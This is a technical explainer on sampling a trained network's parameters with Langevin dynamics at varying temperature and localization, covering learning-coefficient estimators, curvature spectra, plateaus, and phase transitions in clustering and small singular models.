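# Sampling a trained neural network at different temperatures: what it reveals about learned structure

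## Temperature, localization and the posterior around a trained network

A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Training ends at a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter, so a large language model's space has billions of dimensions.

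Researchers can study a trained network by drawing many parameter settings at random from the neighbourhood of the trained one, recording how far the loss rises at each, and inferring how tightly the data constrain the network. The temperature controls how much extra loss a draw may have, and the localization controls how far a draw may move. Some researchers suspect that a hot sampler registers only the broad patterns a network has learned, and that a colder one also registers rarer patterns. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) calls the inverse temperature a "resolution dial". If this suspicion is right, one trained network holds several layers of structure, which researchers could reveal one after another by changing the temperature. But changing the temperature might only rescale a single measurement, or break the sampler.

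The structures of interest are mostly circuits. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as tracking which brackets in a text are still open. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Developers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Sampling around successive checkpoints shows how the neighbourhood changed while the network learned.

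### The distribution and its two settings

Write w for a parameter setting, w∗ for the trained one, and L(w) for the average loss over n data points. Bayesian statistics gives each w a weight proportional to exp(−nL(w)) times a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believed before seeing the data. The result is the posterior. For networks, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, changed it in two ways. They multiplied the loss term by an inverse temperature β, and they centred a Gaussian prior on w∗ to keep the draws nearby. With τ = nβ, the notation of Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, the localized tempered posterior is

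π(w) ∝ exp( −τL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w∗|² ).

The term τL(w) penalizes loss. A setting whose loss exceeds the trained loss by 0.01 has about 90% of the weight of w∗ at τ = 10 and about 0.0045% (e⁻¹⁰) at τ = 1,000. Draws therefore have an extra loss of roughly 1/τ per constrained direction. Raising τ restricts them to settings with lower loss, and if τ is low enough, they may cross into the basin of a different solution.

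*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states that a larger τ makes the measurement more local and less biased, but the sampler moves less and its averages become noisier.

The term with γ penalizes distance from the trained parameters. If the loss were constant, each parameter would scatter around its trained value with standard deviation r = 1/√γ, so r is 0.1 when γ = 100 and about 0.058 when γ = 300. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the same distribution, parameterized by the variance σ² = 1/γ instead of γ. Without the penalty, samples would drift far from the trained network, because the parameters can move in many directions without changing the loss. If the penalty is too strong, the samples follow the Gaussian and carry almost no information about which parameter values the data favour.

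### One step of the sampler

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly in a billion dimensions. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w∗ and repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2)τ∇L_B(w) + (η/2)γ(w∗ − w) + √η ξ.

Here η is the step size, ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and ξ is a new standard Gaussian draw for each parameter at each step. The gradient term, called the drift, is an ordinary training step that moves the parameters towards lower loss. The γ term pulls them back towards w∗ in proportion to their distance from it. The noise pushes them in random directions, which keeps the chain from settling at a minimum. With small steps and a long enough run, the three terms together make the chain visit parameter settings with roughly the frequencies given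 by π.

Each update takes about as much compute as one training step, which is why the method scales. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of a chain, when the loss is still climbing from its starting value, and average over the rest.

### The local learning coefficient

The draws are meant to measure the volume V(ε) of all settings near w∗ whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, up to a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

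If the loss rises as u² along a single direction u, the tolerated interval is |u| < ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If it rises as u⁴, the interval is |u| < ε^(1/4), which is much wider for small ε, and λ = 1/4. A direction that does not affect the loss contributes 0 to λ. When the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ = d/2, half the number of parameters. Directions can also share a constraint. For example, the loss (u + v)² has two parameters but λ = 1/2, because changes in u and v can cancel. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

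The theory behind this, singular learning theory, deals with models, such as neural networks, whose best settings form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is below d/2 for these models.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues is short:

LLC estimate = τ × ( average of L(w) over the draws − L(w∗) ).

Without any pull, the loss u² rises by 1/(2τ) on average, and multiplying by τ gives an estimate of 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/4 for the loss u⁴. Neither estimate depends on τ, so using temperature as a microscope reveals nothing new when the loss is a pure power. If an estimate does vary with τ, the cause must be the pull, a loss whose shape changes with distance, other solutions, or a faulty sampler.

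Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinearity between them. A theorem gives the true coefficients for these networks, and the estimates were accurate up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks the true value is unknown, and they recommend comparing estimates only between closely related models. They also conjecture that a Gaussian pull of suitable strength gives the same coefficient as a sharp boundary.

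λ describes how much precision a solution needs in a given parametrization, so a network with a low λ can still compute something a person would not call simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w that mixes the identity function, with weight w⁸, and a random lookup table, with weight 1 − w⁸. The identity has λ = 1/2 and the table has λ = 1/16, so the table is less complex by this measure.

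### Free energy as a trade between fit and complexity

The same exponent decides how much posterior mass a family of solutions receives. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so low free energy means much mass. Near w∗, that weight is roughly exp(−τL(w∗)) times the volume of settings with extra loss below 1/τ, and this volume shrinks like τ^(−λ). Taking logarithms gives, up to smaller terms,

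F(τ) ≈ τL(w∗) + λ log τ.

The first part penalizes poor fit and the second penalizes complexity. Since the first grows faster with τ, the family that holds most of the mass can change as τ rises. Suppose that family A has a loss 0.01 lower than family B but a complexity coefficient 2 higher. At τ = 100, A's penalty for poor fit is 1 lower than B's but its penalty for complexity is 9.2 higher, so B holds most of the mass. At τ = 10,000, these differences are 100 and 18.4, so A holds most of it. The order changes near τ = 1,460. This is the clearest mechanism by which a colder sampler could reveal a different solution. It requires a sampler that can reach both families, which a strong pull towards one of them prevents.

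*Patterning* (2026) notes that when two solutions have equal loss, λ alone determines which one the posterior favors. All of this concerns Bayesian sampling. *Math for AI safety* considers it a central open question whether the same account predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The estimator also follows from the formula. Differentiating F with respect to τ gives the average loss, and differentiating the right-hand side gives L(w∗) + λ/τ. Subtracting L(w∗) from the average loss and multiplying by τ therefore gives λ.

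### Watanabe's temperature and why practice departs from it

The standard choice of β comes from model selection. Statisticians compare models by their free energy at β = 1, which is hard to compute. A single average of the loss at the right intermediate temperature would equal it, but Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2017) point out in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* that finding this temperature exactly is generally intractable. Watanabe (2013) proved in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that β = 1/log n is good enough for large n. The formulas above put n times the average loss at about nL(w∗) + λ/β, so setting 1/β = log n reproduces the leading terms of the free energy. An error remains at finite n. Imai (2019) identified a term that makes Watanabe's criterion overestimate the log marginal likelihood, and proposed an adjustment,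 in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*.

Watanabe's rule corresponds to τ = n/log n, or about 72,000 for a million data points. Its derivation has nothing to do with which learned structures become visible.

Researchers often use much hotter settings for large networks. Chen and Murfet report that SGLD behaves better at other temperatures, and they cite a theorem of Watanabe's that also covers β = β₀/log n with constants β₀ other than 1. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, they give τ = 10, γ = 300 and chains of 100 steps. Watanabe's rule would give τ = 10 for a data set of about 36 points, which is so far from the limit of large n that a theorem about that limit offers little assurance.

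Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) explain in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the estimators assume the average loss is a straight line when plotted against 1/β. At finite n the line may bend, especially for deep models, and the estimate then depends on the temperatures chosen. They fit the bend and correct for it. Chen and Murfet treat the same dependence as possible information about the network. The two views are compatible, but the second needs evidence that the bend reflects something learned. In 2025 Chen and Murfet wrote that the effect of varying β in transformers had not been well studied beyond choosing sampler settings.

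### Curvature

The simplest description of the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl. Its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions are the eigenvalues μ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Moving a distance u from the minimum along one of these directions raises the loss by ½μu².

A trained network is rarely at an exact minimum of its training loss, so the Hessian of the loss may have negative eigenvalues. Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the displaced model. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so it has a minimum at the checkpoint, where the two sets of predictions are identical. Its Hessian at the checkpoint is the Fisher information matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative.

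Curvature and the LLC measure different things. Directions along which the loss rises as u⁴ and directions along which it stays flat both have zero curvature, but they contribute 1/4 and 0 to λ respectively. An older approximation to the free energy includes the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined if any eigenvalue is zero, and Lau and colleagues reject it for networks for that reason. λ does not depend on how steep a quadratic direction is, but an estimate at finite τ does. Draws along a direction of curvature μ have variance 1/(τμ + γ), so the loss controls their spread where μ is well above γ/τ, and the localizing pull controls it where μ is well below. At γ = 300, the dividing line is a curvature of 30 when τ = 10 and 0.03 when τ = 10,000. Cooling therefore brings shallower directions under the control of the loss. For a quadratic loss, the estimate equals half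 the number of directions above the line, counted with a gradual cutoff.

### Hot, cold and other meanings of temperature

A smaller τ means a higher temperature. In the localized posterior, τ multiplies only the loss and leaves the pull unchanged. Another option is to divide the whole exponent by a temperature T, which tempers the loss and prior together. Experiments on the cold posterior effect, the finding that Bayesian neural networks often predict better at T below one, frequently do this. The variance along a direction of curvature μ is then T/(τμ + γ), so lowering T shrinks the variance by the same factor in every direction, and the loss still controls the directions with curvature above γ/τ. Tempering the loss alone changes the relative widths and which directions the loss controls.

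The temperature of a tempered posterior affects which parameters are sampled. It is different from the temperature setting in chatbots, which keeps the parameters fixed and makes generated text more or less varied by rescaling the scores used to pick the next token.

### Three ways to read a change

When an estimate changes with τ or r, it may be because sampling has revealed new structure. The evidence would be a qualitative change, in which either a different family of solutions dominates the posterior or components that looked equally constrained begin to differ. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) describes such changes in mixture models, reduced-rank regression and small neural networks. As the temperature falls and β rises, the posterior in these models concentrates on regions where the model uses fewer degrees of freedom, and its fluctuations peak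 near the transition. Structure that appears on cooling is therefore not necessarily finer.

The estimate may instead have changed only in scale. If the pull alone determines where the draws land, the average rise in loss is the same at every τ, so doubling τ doubles every estimate. Each component's estimate then rises steadily with temperature, but the components stay in the same order and the draws contain no new information.

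Alternatively, the sampler may not have worked properly. Lau and colleagues warn that too small a step keeps the chain from reaching equilibrium and makes the estimate too low, while too large a step makes the chain unstable. Estimates can also be negative, although λ never is, for example when the centre w∗ is not a minimum. For the loss ½(u − 0.2)² with w∗ at u = 0 and τ = γ = 100, even perfect sampling gives −1.25, because the draws shift towards nearby points with lower loss.

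Short chains also cause problems. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on Pythia-1B at γ = 100 and Watanabe's τ, which was 636 for their data. With the smaller of their two step sizes, the pull toward the trained weights removed only about 8% of a displacement over the 160 steps, and the noise carried the weights to about three times their typical size. Across the settings they tried, at least 21 of 24 test conditions gave negative estimates. Keeping the draws close enough to the trained weights to preserve the model's predictions would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss gradient had no noticeable influence. A temperature sweep can still produce a smooth curve under these conditions, so the curve should be checked against something independent of the sampler, such as an exact solution or an experiment on the circuit itself.

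## Loss basins whose curvatures are known

If the loss around a trained network is an exact quadratic bowl, a short calculation gives the LLC estimate at every temperature, without a sampler. Put w∗ at the bottom of the bowl and let the loss rise by ½μu² along each of d perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature μ. The loss term and the pull are both proportional to u², so they add up, and along each direction the draws follow a Gaussian with the variance given earlier, 1/(τμ + γ), or r²/(1 + τr²μ). The loss along that direction therefore rises by ½μr²/(1 + τr²μ) on average. Multiplying by τ and summing over the directions gives

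LLC estimate = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ).

The threshold is the dividing line described earlier, γ/τ, or 1/(τr²). A direction whose curvature μ is well above the threshold contributes almost ½, one well below it contributes about ½τr²μ, and one exactly on it contributes ¼. The sum is therefore a soft count, roughly half the number of directions above the threshold. The cutoff is gradual, since τ must rise 81-fold to take a direction from 10% to 90% of its full contribution.

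As Ji and colleagues note, this sum is half the effective number of parameters, which David MacKay defined in 1992 and Bayesian statisticians have used for decades. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses MacKay's quantity to measure how many parameters the data have determined. The quantity is the sum of h/(h + z) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian, where z is the strength of a regularizer. Setting h = τμ and z = 1/r² gives twice the sum above. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains the same quantity by comparing the spread of the parameters before and after seeing the data. In the bowl, the data shrink the variance along a direction from r² to r²/(1 + τr²μ), so they remove a fraction τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ) of it, which is half at the threshold.

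### Plateaus and gapless spectra

Suppose r = 1 and the bowl has thirty directions, ten with each of the curvatures 1, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. The table gives each group's contribution.

| τ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10⁻⁴ | Curvature 10⁻⁸ | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 10⁴ | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 7.50 |
| 10⁶ | 5.00 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 10.00 |
| 10⁸ | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
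| 10¹⁰ | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 14.95 |

The estimate plotted against log τ is a staircase with plateaus near 5 and 10 and a final one at 15. The true LLC is 15 at every τ. Someone who measured only around τ = 10⁶ would find a stable value of 10 and could easily mistake it for the LLC.

Cooling can reverse the order of two components' estimates. Suppose one component has ten directions of curvature 1 and another has thirty of curvature 10⁻⁴. At τ = 10² their estimates are 4.95 and 0.15, and at τ = 10⁶ they are 5.00 and 14.85. This reversal cannot happen at temperatures so high that every τr²μ is small, because changing τ then only rescales the estimates by the same factor. In a quadratic bowl, a temperature sweep is an indirect way to measure the spectrum (the set of curvatures), so even the reversal adds no information to a list of the curvatures.

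The flat stretches exist because neighbouring groups differ by a factor of 10,000. If they differed by a factor of only 100, the estimate would still climb between them at about 60% of its steepest rate, and the staircase would look like a slightly wavy ramp.

When the curvatures have no gaps at all, even the waves disappear. For example, the curvatures might follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is μ₁i^(−α). If α = 2 and there are very many directions, the estimate is about 0.785 times the square root of τr²μ₁, which gives 78 when τr²μ₁ = 10⁴ and 785 when τr²μ₁ = 10⁶. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the estimate is a straight line, with no temperature at which a new layer of structure appears.

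Which of these pictures fits real networks depends partly on how finely one measures. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* describes the usual finding as a few large eigenvalues separated by a gap from the rest, which are near zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, also describes distinct clusters, including a large bulk near zero and a few isolated outliers. He traces them to nearby configurations so symmetric that many eigenvalues coincide. Moving away from such a configuration splits the coinciding eigenvalues into clusters. Such clusters would produce plateaus if the ratios between them were large enough. But a bulk "near zero" may cover many powers of ten, and a temperature sweep would spread it out.

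Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) examined the bulk in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained language models with 150 million parameters, not counting the embedding layers, and estimated curvatures over six orders of magnitude. They used up to 1,200 successive products of the curvature matrix with a vector, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier work on large language models. In many runs, the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,192 large curvatures, the number of tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a power-law tail. The head lay mostly in the layer that turns the network's final state into token scores, and the tail was spread over all types of layer. The split disappeared at a batch size of 1,024, which they attribute to the optimizer's rescaling of the parameters. A wide enough gap after the head could cause one plateau near 4,100, but the tail would cause none. Ji and colleagues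 found no gap in the components of Pythia-1B.

The tail's exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for this kind of loss equals the Fisher information matrix, and about 0.65 for the Hessian. Exponents this small can make the soft count much larger than a sharp count. With α = 1, 150 million directions and τr²μ₁ = 10⁴, ten thousand directions lie above the threshold, so a sharp count would give 5,000. If the power law continues down to the smallest curvature, which is further than anyone has measured, the soft count gives about 48,000, because the millions of directions below the threshold each add a little. Raising τ a hundredfold then multiplies the estimate by about 52, which is not far from the factor of 100 that pure rescaling would give. For such a spectrum, it would be hard to tell from the curve alone whether cooling had made the loss constrain more directions.

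### When temperature and localization are one setting

In the soft count, τ and r appear only in the product τr², because a quadratic bowl has no natural unit of distance. Writing u = rz turns the pull into a standard Gaussian for z and the loss term into ½τr²μz². Raising τ a hundredfold therefore changes the estimate exactly as widening r tenfold does, although the draws land at different distances. Estimates from a grid of temperatures and radii all fall on a single curve when plotted against τr².

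Ji and colleagues point out that halving r while multiplying τ by four leaves the quadratic prediction unchanged and cuts the leading correction from other terms to a quarter. If measurements at the two settings agree, the loss is close to quadratic over the distances sampled. If they disagree, either the loss is not close to quadratic over those distances or the sampler has failed.

The product of τ and r that matters depends on the power of u in the loss. For a loss of u⁴, substituting u = rz into τu⁴ gives τr⁴z⁴, so a purely quartic basin depends on τ and r only through τr⁴. A basin with both quadratic and quartic terms has a characteristic length, the distance at which the quartic term overtakes the quadratic one, so τ and r become separate settings.

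When the loss is K(u) = u² + 10⁴u⁴ and the pull is too weak to have any effect, the LLC estimate depends on the temperature. The two terms are equal at |u| = 0.01. Near the bottom the quadratic term dominates, so the LLC is ½. Hot draws mostly land further out, where the quartic term dominates, so they give a lower estimate. The estimate is about 0.25 at τ = 1, 0.27 at τ = 100, 0.37 at τ = 10⁴, 0.49 at τ = 10⁶ and 0.50 at τ = 10⁸. It has two plateaus even though the loss has only one basin and one parameter, and the curvature at the bottom is 2 at every temperature. A measurement at τ = 100 would suggest that the minimum is singular when it is ordinary. With a strong pull, say r = 0.001, the draws would never reach the region where the quartic term dominates.

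Other basins drift for so long that no plateau appears in practice. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solved the case u²v², whose low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. Its LLC is ½, but the volume law contains an extra logarithm. With the pull centred on the crossing point, the estimate is approximately

½ − 1/(log(16τr⁴) − 0.577).

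At τ = 10⁴ and r = 2 this is 0.43. At the same radius, it reaches 0.49 at a τ of about 10⁴¹. A single singular point can thus produce a slow rise over many powers of ten in τ, without any finer structure at lower temperatures.

A quadratic approximation to a real network's loss stays accurate for longer late in training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss at each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, continued training on that, and compared the result with ordinary training. The approximation predicted the drop in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training budget from checkpoints halfway through training, and for 8.4% to 10% of the budget from checkpoints at 90%, where 10% was the most the experiment could show. This is only indirect evidence about sampling, because an optimizer follows one path, whereas Langevin noise pushes all the parameters at once. With 150 million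 parameters and r = 0.1, a draw from the pull alone lands about 1,200 units from w∗.

### Does changing the temperature only rescale the loss?

Changing the temperature seems unable to reveal anything, because τ only multiplies the loss in the posterior, and multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its LLC.

Both premises are correct. If the loss is multiplied by a, the settings with loss below ε are those that previously had loss below ε/a, so their volume shrinks with the same exponent as ε falls. But the exponent describes the limit as ε approaches zero, and a sampler runs at one particular τ. Ji and colleagues answer with the quadratic bowl, where the estimate approaches half the number of curved directions as τ grows at a fixed radius, however steep those directions are. At finite τ, the estimate depends on the curvatures and the radius. If the loss in the thirty-direction example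 were 10,000 times as large, the estimate at τ = 10² would be 10 instead of 5, and the LLC would still be 15.

The dependence on scale can be useful, because the LLC does not measure the size of an effect. Ji and colleagues consider a model whose output is Gaussian with mean sθ and variance 1, trained to θ = 1. Its LLC is ½ for every positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of s²/2, which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.00005 for s = 0.01. At τ = 100 and r = 1, the LLC estimates are 0.495 for s = 1 and 0.005 for s = 0.01, which distinguishes the strong parameter from the weak one. At τ = 10⁸, both estimates are about 0.5.

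So the objection is right about the LLC but wrong about estimates of it, except when the pull overwhelms the loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran into this problem when sampling within a small subspace of a language model's weights. The curvature there was so slight that the pull dominated, and the coefficient could not distinguish an ordinary minimum from a singular one in any direction. The paper therefore reported the coefficient only for comparison and set no threshold on it. It also extrapolated to the cold limit from measurements at three temperatures, which works only if the loss has some influence on the draws at those temperatures.

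### Measuring fluctuations instead of averages

The estimator has a second form that uses the variance of the loss over the draws instead of its average:

variance form = τ² × ( variance of L(w) over the draws ).

The variance form comes from the second derivative of the free energy, as the average form came from the first. The second derivative is minus the variance of the loss, and it is also roughly −λ/τ², so multiplying the variance by τ² gives roughly λ. For a loss that is a pure power without a pull, both forms equal λ exactly.

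*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proposed this form and proved that it converges to the true learning coefficient, which mathematicians call the real log canonical threshold, when β = c/log n for a constant c. Imai tested it on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, for which λ is exactly 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations at each sample size, the average estimate was 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000, and individual estimates scattered by about 0.14. An older method of Watanabe's compares the average loss at two temperatures, so it needs two sampling runs. It did nearly as well when the temperatures were far enough apart, but its estimates scattered by 0.8 or more when the temperatures were close together.

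The variance form does not require a value for L(w∗). This helps in the middle of training, when the checkpoint is not at a minimum and the average form can turn negative. But a slope in the loss still affects the variance form. For a loss that is a tilted plane with gradient g and no curvature, Cai shows that the average form gives −τ²r²|g|² and the variance form gives +τ²r²|g|², so a positive result from the variance form does not prove that the data constrain anything.

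Noise is the larger difficulty, because researchers usually evaluate the loss on a random batch, and τ² magnifies the batch noise along with the signal. In one of Cai's tests, on the loss u² with τ = 10⁴, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.002 raised the result from 0.55, the correct value for that sampler, to 6.8, even after averaging 64 evaluations per draw. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each draw on several independent batches, estimating the noise from their disagreement, and subtracting it. The correction brought the result down to 0.58.

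The correction can reverse the apparent trend in the variance. For five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the corrected variance rose in every network. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value. The rise did not consistently persist when Cai also removed the part of the loss that varied linearly along the sampler's path, so it may have little to do with curvature.

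In a quadratic bowl, the variance form replaces τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ) with its square. A direction at the threshold then contributes ⅛ instead of ¼, and the cutoff is somewhat sharper. The thirty-direction example gives 4.90 at τ = 10², 6.25 at 10⁴ and 9.90 at 10⁶. The two forms nearly agree on the plateaus and differ on the steps because, for any loss, the slope of the average form against log τ (natural logarithm) equals the average form minus the variance form, as Ji and colleagues show. A single well-sampled run is therefore enough to tell whether the estimate is on a plateau, without sweeping τ.

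The variance form is what physicists call a heat capacity, the energy a system absorbs per degree of warming, which is also proportional to the variance of the energy. In classical physics, each direction in which the energy is quadratic adds ½ to the heat capacity, in suitable units. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) applies the idea to statistics, with the number of data points N as the inverse temperature. The paper's "learning capacity" measures how quickly predictions improve as data arrive. For a Gaussian model with K unknown means, it is K/[2(1 + N₀/N)²], where N₀ is the number of observations equivalent to the prior. This is the squared soft count with N/N₀ in place of τr²μ.

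With few data, the prior fixes the parameters and the capacity is near zero, which LaMont and Wiggins compare to the freezing out of motions in a gas. As data accumulate, the capacity rises through plateaus at multiples of ½. If the means must be whole numbers, the capacity returns to zero once there are enough data to single out one value for each mean, because nothing is left to fluctuate. *Learning Capacity* (2023) uses the same quantity as an effective dimension and shows that for a quadratic loss it equals half the rank of the Hessian, so parameter combinations that have no effect on the loss add nothing to it.

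Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, extends the analogy to the singular fluctuation, a second constant in Watanabe's theory. It governs the gap between training and test error, and equals half the sum of the posterior variances of the data points' log-likelihoods. In a two-component Gaussian mixture, Plummer found that the singular fluctuation fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2, as did the uncertainty about how many points belonged to each component.

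However, identifying the singular fluctuation with specific heat is a mistake. Plummer equates the sum of the variances of each data point's log-likelihood with the variance of the total log-likelihood, which also includes covariances between data points. In an ordinary model with d well-determined parameters and β = 1, the sum approaches d and the variance of the total approaches d/2. Imai quotes the correct relation from Watanabe, in which the variance of the total log-likelihood at β = 1, averaged over data sets, tends to λ plus the rate at which the singular fluctuation changes with β. Specific heat is therefore a finite-temperature quantity related to the LLC, and it generally differs from the singular fluctuation.

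The analogy is most useful for detecting when a single bowl is the wrong description. In a quadratic bowl with w∗ at the bottom, both forms can only rise as τ rises, and the variance form never exceeds the average form. Two competing solutions break this pattern, because the difference in their losses increases the variance when draws switch between them. In the earlier free-energy example, the two families hold equal mass at τ ≈ 1,460, where switching alone adds about 40 to the variance form. If the sampler can move between the families, a peak that large would be hard to mistake for the effect of a few more directions crossing a threshold.

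## Small models with sharp transitions in temperature

In a quadratic bowl, the loss gradually constrains more directions as the temperature falls, and nothing new appears at any particular temperature. But in some small models, a feature that was entirely absent appears at a definite temperature, which theorists can often calculate in advance. These models are the best evidence that temperature can work like a magnification setting, so we need to know what makes their transitions sharp and whether trained deep networks share those properties.

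### Clusters that split on cooling

The clearest example is deterministic annealing, a clustering method that dates from 1990. Clustering represents many data points by a few centres. Ordinary algorithms assign each point to its nearest centre. Deterministic annealing instead spreads each point x over all the centres y, with probabilities proportional to exp(−|x − y|²/T). At a high temperature T, a point belongs almost equally to every centre, and as T approaches zero it belongs only to the nearest one. At each temperature the algorithm places the centres so as to minimize

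F = −T × ( average over x of log Σ exp(−|x − y|²/T) ),

where the sum runs over the centres. It then lowers T slightly and continues from there.

Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, explains that at high temperature all the centres sit at the mean of the data, however many there are. To find out when they separate, take data on a line with mean 0 and variance v, and put two centres at −a and a. The formula becomes

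F = v + a² − T × ( average of log[2 cosh(2ax/T)] ).

For small a, log cosh z is about z²/2, so moving the centres apart changes F by a²(1 − 2v/T). This change is positive when T is above 2v, so the centres stay together, and negative when T is below 2v, so they separate. With data in several dimensions, v is the variance along the direction in which the data spread most (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix), and the centres separate along that direction.

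Suppose half the points lie at −2 and half at 2. The variance is 4, so the critical temperature is 8. Minimizing F gives a = 2 tanh(4a/T), whose only solution is a = 0 when T is 8 or more. Below that, a is 0.39 at T = 7.9, 1.16 at T = 7, 1.55 at T = 6 and 1.92 at T = 4. Cooling to just over 1% below the critical temperature therefore moves the centres almost a fifth of the way to their final positions. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) shows the same split for 200 points in two groups around ±2.

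Data with structure at two scales produce two rounds of splitting. If equal numbers of points lie at −11, −9, 9 and 11, the overall variance is 101, and the model first splits into one cluster per pair at T = 202. The variance within a pair is 1, so the pairs split near T = 2. Over the hundredfold range between these temperatures, the model has exactly two clusters. Rose (1991), in *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, calculated the first critical temperature exactly and the later ones approximately, because after the first split a cluster's variance depends on how the centres share the points, which depends on T. Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim (2020), in *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering*, use such a sequence of splits to estimate the number of clusters at each scale.

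A split does not prove that the data contain two groups, because even with a single round cloud of points, the centres leave the mean when the temperature falls to twice the cloud's variance. Rose ran the algorithm on data from six Gaussians of equal variance. As the temperature fell, it found one, two, three, four, five and six clusters in turn, and then 19. The last step, which Rose calls an "explosion", happens when T reaches the scale of a single Gaussian, because a round cloud has no preferred direction in which to split. A long range of temperatures without any split, such as the one from 202 to 2, is better evidence for real groups.

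The transition is sharp partly because the two centres are interchangeable. This symmetry makes F depend only on a², so a = 0 is always a stationary point, and it can turn from a minimum into a maximum. The transition is also sharp because the algorithm minimizes F. If the algorithm instead drew the centres at random, with weights proportional to exp(−nF/T) for n data points, they would scatter around the mean even above the critical temperature, and the transition would become sharp only as n grew.

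The hidden units of a neural network are also interchangeable, but training has already made them different, and the localizing pull keeps them different. Networks may also lack the separated scales. A power-law spectrum of curvatures, like the one Meterez and colleagues measured, has no gap like the one between 202 and 2.

Temperature also plays a different role in clustering. As Rose notes, minimizing F amounts to fitting a mixture of Gaussians whose variance is set by T (T/2 in each direction). Cooling therefore changes the model itself, whereas changing the temperature of a tempered posterior leaves the model the same and changes the weight on the loss.

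### Fluctuations in three singular models

*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* tempers an actual posterior over parameters. It samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients to make long moves, at values of β = τ/n spanning several orders of magnitude. For each of three models, it tracks one quantity that summarizes the model's structure and that quantity's susceptibility, which is β times the quantity's variance over the draws.

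The first model is a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians with means μ and −μ, and the measured quantity is |μ|. Its susceptibility peaks between a hot regime, in which the components contribute about equally, and a cold regime, in which one configuration dominates. The value of |μ| indicates whether the two components coincide or are separated, much like the distance between centres in clustering. It is the same for the mirror-image solutions μ and −μ, and under a symmetric prior the exact posterior gives them equal weight at every β, so the peak does not support the paper's interpretation that the posterior comes to prefer one of them.

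The second model, reduced-rank regression, predicts several outputs from several inputs through a matrix of limited rank. As β rises, the matrix's second singular value falls towards zero, leaving a matrix of rank one. The susceptibility peaks near this drop in rank.

The third model is a network with ten hidden units that learns to imitate another network. The strength s of a unit is the size of its input weight times the size of its output weight, and the effective number of units is (Σs)²/Σs². This equals 10 if all the units are equally strong and 1 if a single unit dominates. The effective number falls as β rises, and the susceptibility peaks at values of β where draws with different numbers of active units coexist.

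In both the regression and the network, lowering the temperature removes structure. At high temperature, the prior produces a second singular value and extra active units that the data do not support. Samples drawn at lower temperatures lack them.

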